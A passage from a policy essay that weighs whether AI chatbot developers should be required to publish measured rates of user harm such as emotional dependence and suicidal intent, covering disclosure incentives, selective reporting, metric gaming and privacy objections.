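Adam's Law will also make its own success harder to judge. From July 2027, developers must by default limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day and turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though parents can change these settings. If developers measured dependence among teenagers before and after that date, in California and in states without such limits, they could estimate whether the limits helped. But no one has to take the earlier measurement, and by the first audits in 2029 it may be too late.

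### The cost of publishing a rate

Publishing figures on users' distress can bring a developer bad headlines. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Reporters multiplied that by 800 million users and put "more than a million people" in their headlines. The arithmetic was correct, but the number alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT had made anyone suicidal. A developer that published nothing would avoid such headlines, however many of its users were in danger.

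Publishing can also help people who sue. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that a court had combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that lawyers planned to file more. According to Levy, eight states sued the company in October, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults. A published rate could help a plaintiff show that OpenAI knew how common a problem was, though it wouldn't prove that ChatGPT had harmed a particular person.

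Keeping the rate of harm secret gives limited protection, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Secrecy can also add to a developer's liability, as when a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about risks to children. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits may therefore prefer not to measure the harm at all. This is risky too, since a court may decide that the company should have known about the harm, but a plaintiff will find that harder to prove than actual knowledge recorded in the company's documents.

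### Why silence costs so little

In theory, people should treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose five developers have dependence rates of 0.05%, 0.10%, 0.15%, 0.20% and 0.25%, and everyone knows they have measured them. If none of them publishes, people will assume each has the average rate, 0.15%. The two developers with lower rates therefore gain by publishing. Once they do, the average of the other three is 0.20%, so the developer with 0.15% gains by publishing too. The developer with 0.20% then does the same. Only the developer with the highest rate stays silent, and people can guess that its rate is the highest. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

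The argument doesn't hold for chatbots, because people can't tell whether a silent developer has a figure and can't trust or compare the figures that others publish. A silent developer may have found a high rate, found a low rate or never measured it, and a rival's 0.05% may only reflect a narrower definition.

Developers can therefore publish good news and leave out the rest. Suppose four companies of the same size start with the same rate of emotional dependence, and their rates then change by −30%, −10%, +10% and +30%. If only the two companies whose rates fell publish, readers will see an average fall of 20%, although the overall rate did not change. An audit of the published figures would not reveal this, because every figure could be accurate.

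In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the Raine family's lawsuit included "selective portions" of Adam's chats that needed more context. When a company publishes only some of its harm rates, readers also need context, including the rates it measured but left out.

Companies sometimes disclose despite these incentives. OpenAI published its prevalence estimates, and Anthropic published a trend that had got worse. Some companies may value a reputation for openness, and some researchers will push for publication. But the three former officials who wrote for Georgetown Law thought companies were unlikely to adopt their proposals voluntarily, because some could conflict with how the companies make money. The proposals included a public log of incidents and regular statistics on complaints about flattering chatbots.

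### The internal document on life advice

On 29 November 2026, the New York Times reported on a leaked document which estimated that users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. The document showed that OpenAI had figures it had not published. Faisal recounts that OpenAI's model behaviour team also found faults in ChatGPT's relationship advice. The team warned that ChatGPT could analyse a situation before it had enough context, and give definite answers to questions that have none, such as "Will he love me again?"

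OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working with mental health experts on a test of how new models answer difficult questions about relationships, but didn't say when the test would be ready. OpenAI could already have published the 15% figure in Signals, its public series on ChatGPT use.

This is good evidence that OpenAI studies sensitive uses more closely than its published figures suggest. It doesn't show that the company has a monthly rate of emotional dependence, because 15% is the share of conversations on a subject, and most people who ask for advice are not dependent. The company may also have had ordinary reasons not to publish, such as doubts about the classifier. Leaks are also selective, because employees choose which documents to share, and a company with no leaks looks better than one with leaks.

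### When a rate becomes a target

If a regulator or a company's board sets a target for a harm rate, the developer can meet it by helping users or by changing what it counts. In Anthropic's December 2025 sample, moderate or severe attachment appeared in about 0.3% of conversations, and severe attachment in about 0.08%. A developer that promised to halve its attachment rate could switch from the broader definition to the narrower one and report a fall of more than 70% without any change in users' attachment. It could defend the switch as a way to concentrate on the people most in need.

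A target for crisis referrals could harm users directly. If newspapers rank chatbots by their yearly referral totals, a developer can improve its position by requiring stronger evidence of danger before its chatbot suggests a crisis line. Some people who would have been referred then won't be. A target for the undesired-response rate is safer because failing to suggest help counts against the developer, but the developer still defines which responses are undesired.

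### The case against mandatory figures

Lawmakers could remove much of the penalty for honesty by requiring every large developer to publish a harm rate, but the measures are immature. Experts often disagree about whether a message shows an emotional bond, and small classifier errors can double the measured rate of a rare harm. A law would make such numbers seem more reliable than they are, and it could keep a poor method in use for years. California passed SB 243 in October 2025, but the first reports aren't due until after July 2027. If the law had specified the best classifier of 2025, developers would have to use an outdated one for those reports.

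Requiring developers to publish these figures would also encourage unfair comparisons. Suppose that 2% of a companion app's users are dependent, compared with 0.1% of an office assistant's. The app may attract lonely people and help many of them, but a ranking would make it look 20 times as harmful. Its developer could improve the figure fastest by closing the accounts of its most attached users, who might then move to a less careful service. People already compare unlike figures. Faisal, for example, follows the 15% of ChatGPT conversations with a finding that about 6% of Claude users sought personal guidance. The first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of users, and the two companies may define advice differently.

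The surveillance objection is harder to answer. To measure dependence from chats, a developer has to examine weeks or months of a person's conversations. A legal duty would extend that examination to people who never agreed to it, and would push companies that delete chats quickly to keep them longer. Records of who seemed dependent could leak, or a court could order a company to hand them over.

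Small developers would gain little from publishing. If a companion app has 50,000 users and 0.15% of them are dependent, that is 75 people. Even if every user were labeled correctly, chance variation would hide any fall in that number smaller than about 40%.

### What a narrower duty could require

A law can set the date of publication and let each developer choose its classifier. The developer would name its measures in advance and publish the results for all of them every six months, including any that got worse. When it changed a method, it would publish results under both the old and new methods. Readers would mainly compare each developer with its own past, which avoids most of the unfairness of ranking developers against each other.

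Shared definitions would help with the comparisons that people make anyway. Experts could agree on what counts as dependence and label a common set of conversations from people who had consented to their use. Each developer would run its own classifier on that set and publish its errors. The definition wouldn't be much use unless it applied across states, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026.

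The law could also require a range instead of a single number. OpenAI's figure for emotional reliance is 0.15% of users, but given plausible error rates for a classifier, the true figure could be from about 0.06% to 0.28%. With 800 million users, that is between roughly 500,000 and 2.2 million people. This range would make a less striking headline than "more than a million", but it would give readers a better idea of how uncertain the estimate is. It would also be harder for a developer to claim to be safer than a competitor if their ranges overlapped.

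The privacy objection is now somewhat weaker for suicidal intent, because state laws already require chatbots to detect it. To publish a rate, a developer mostly has to add up labels its software has already produced. Those laws don't require software to detect emotional dependence, and forcing developers to search everyone's chats for it would be a large new intrusion. A better law would require developers to regularly send a questionnaire to a random sample of users who agree to answer. Small companies could be exempt, as they are from the audits in Adam's Law.

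Lawmakers who think even this is premature could require developers to disclose which harms they measure, how often and when they last did so, but not the results. That would reveal which developers had a figure and chose not to publish it, which would make withholding it look worse. On its own, though, this requirement would give developers another reason not to measure, so it would have to come with a duty to measure, like the one SB 243 already imposes for suicidal thoughts.
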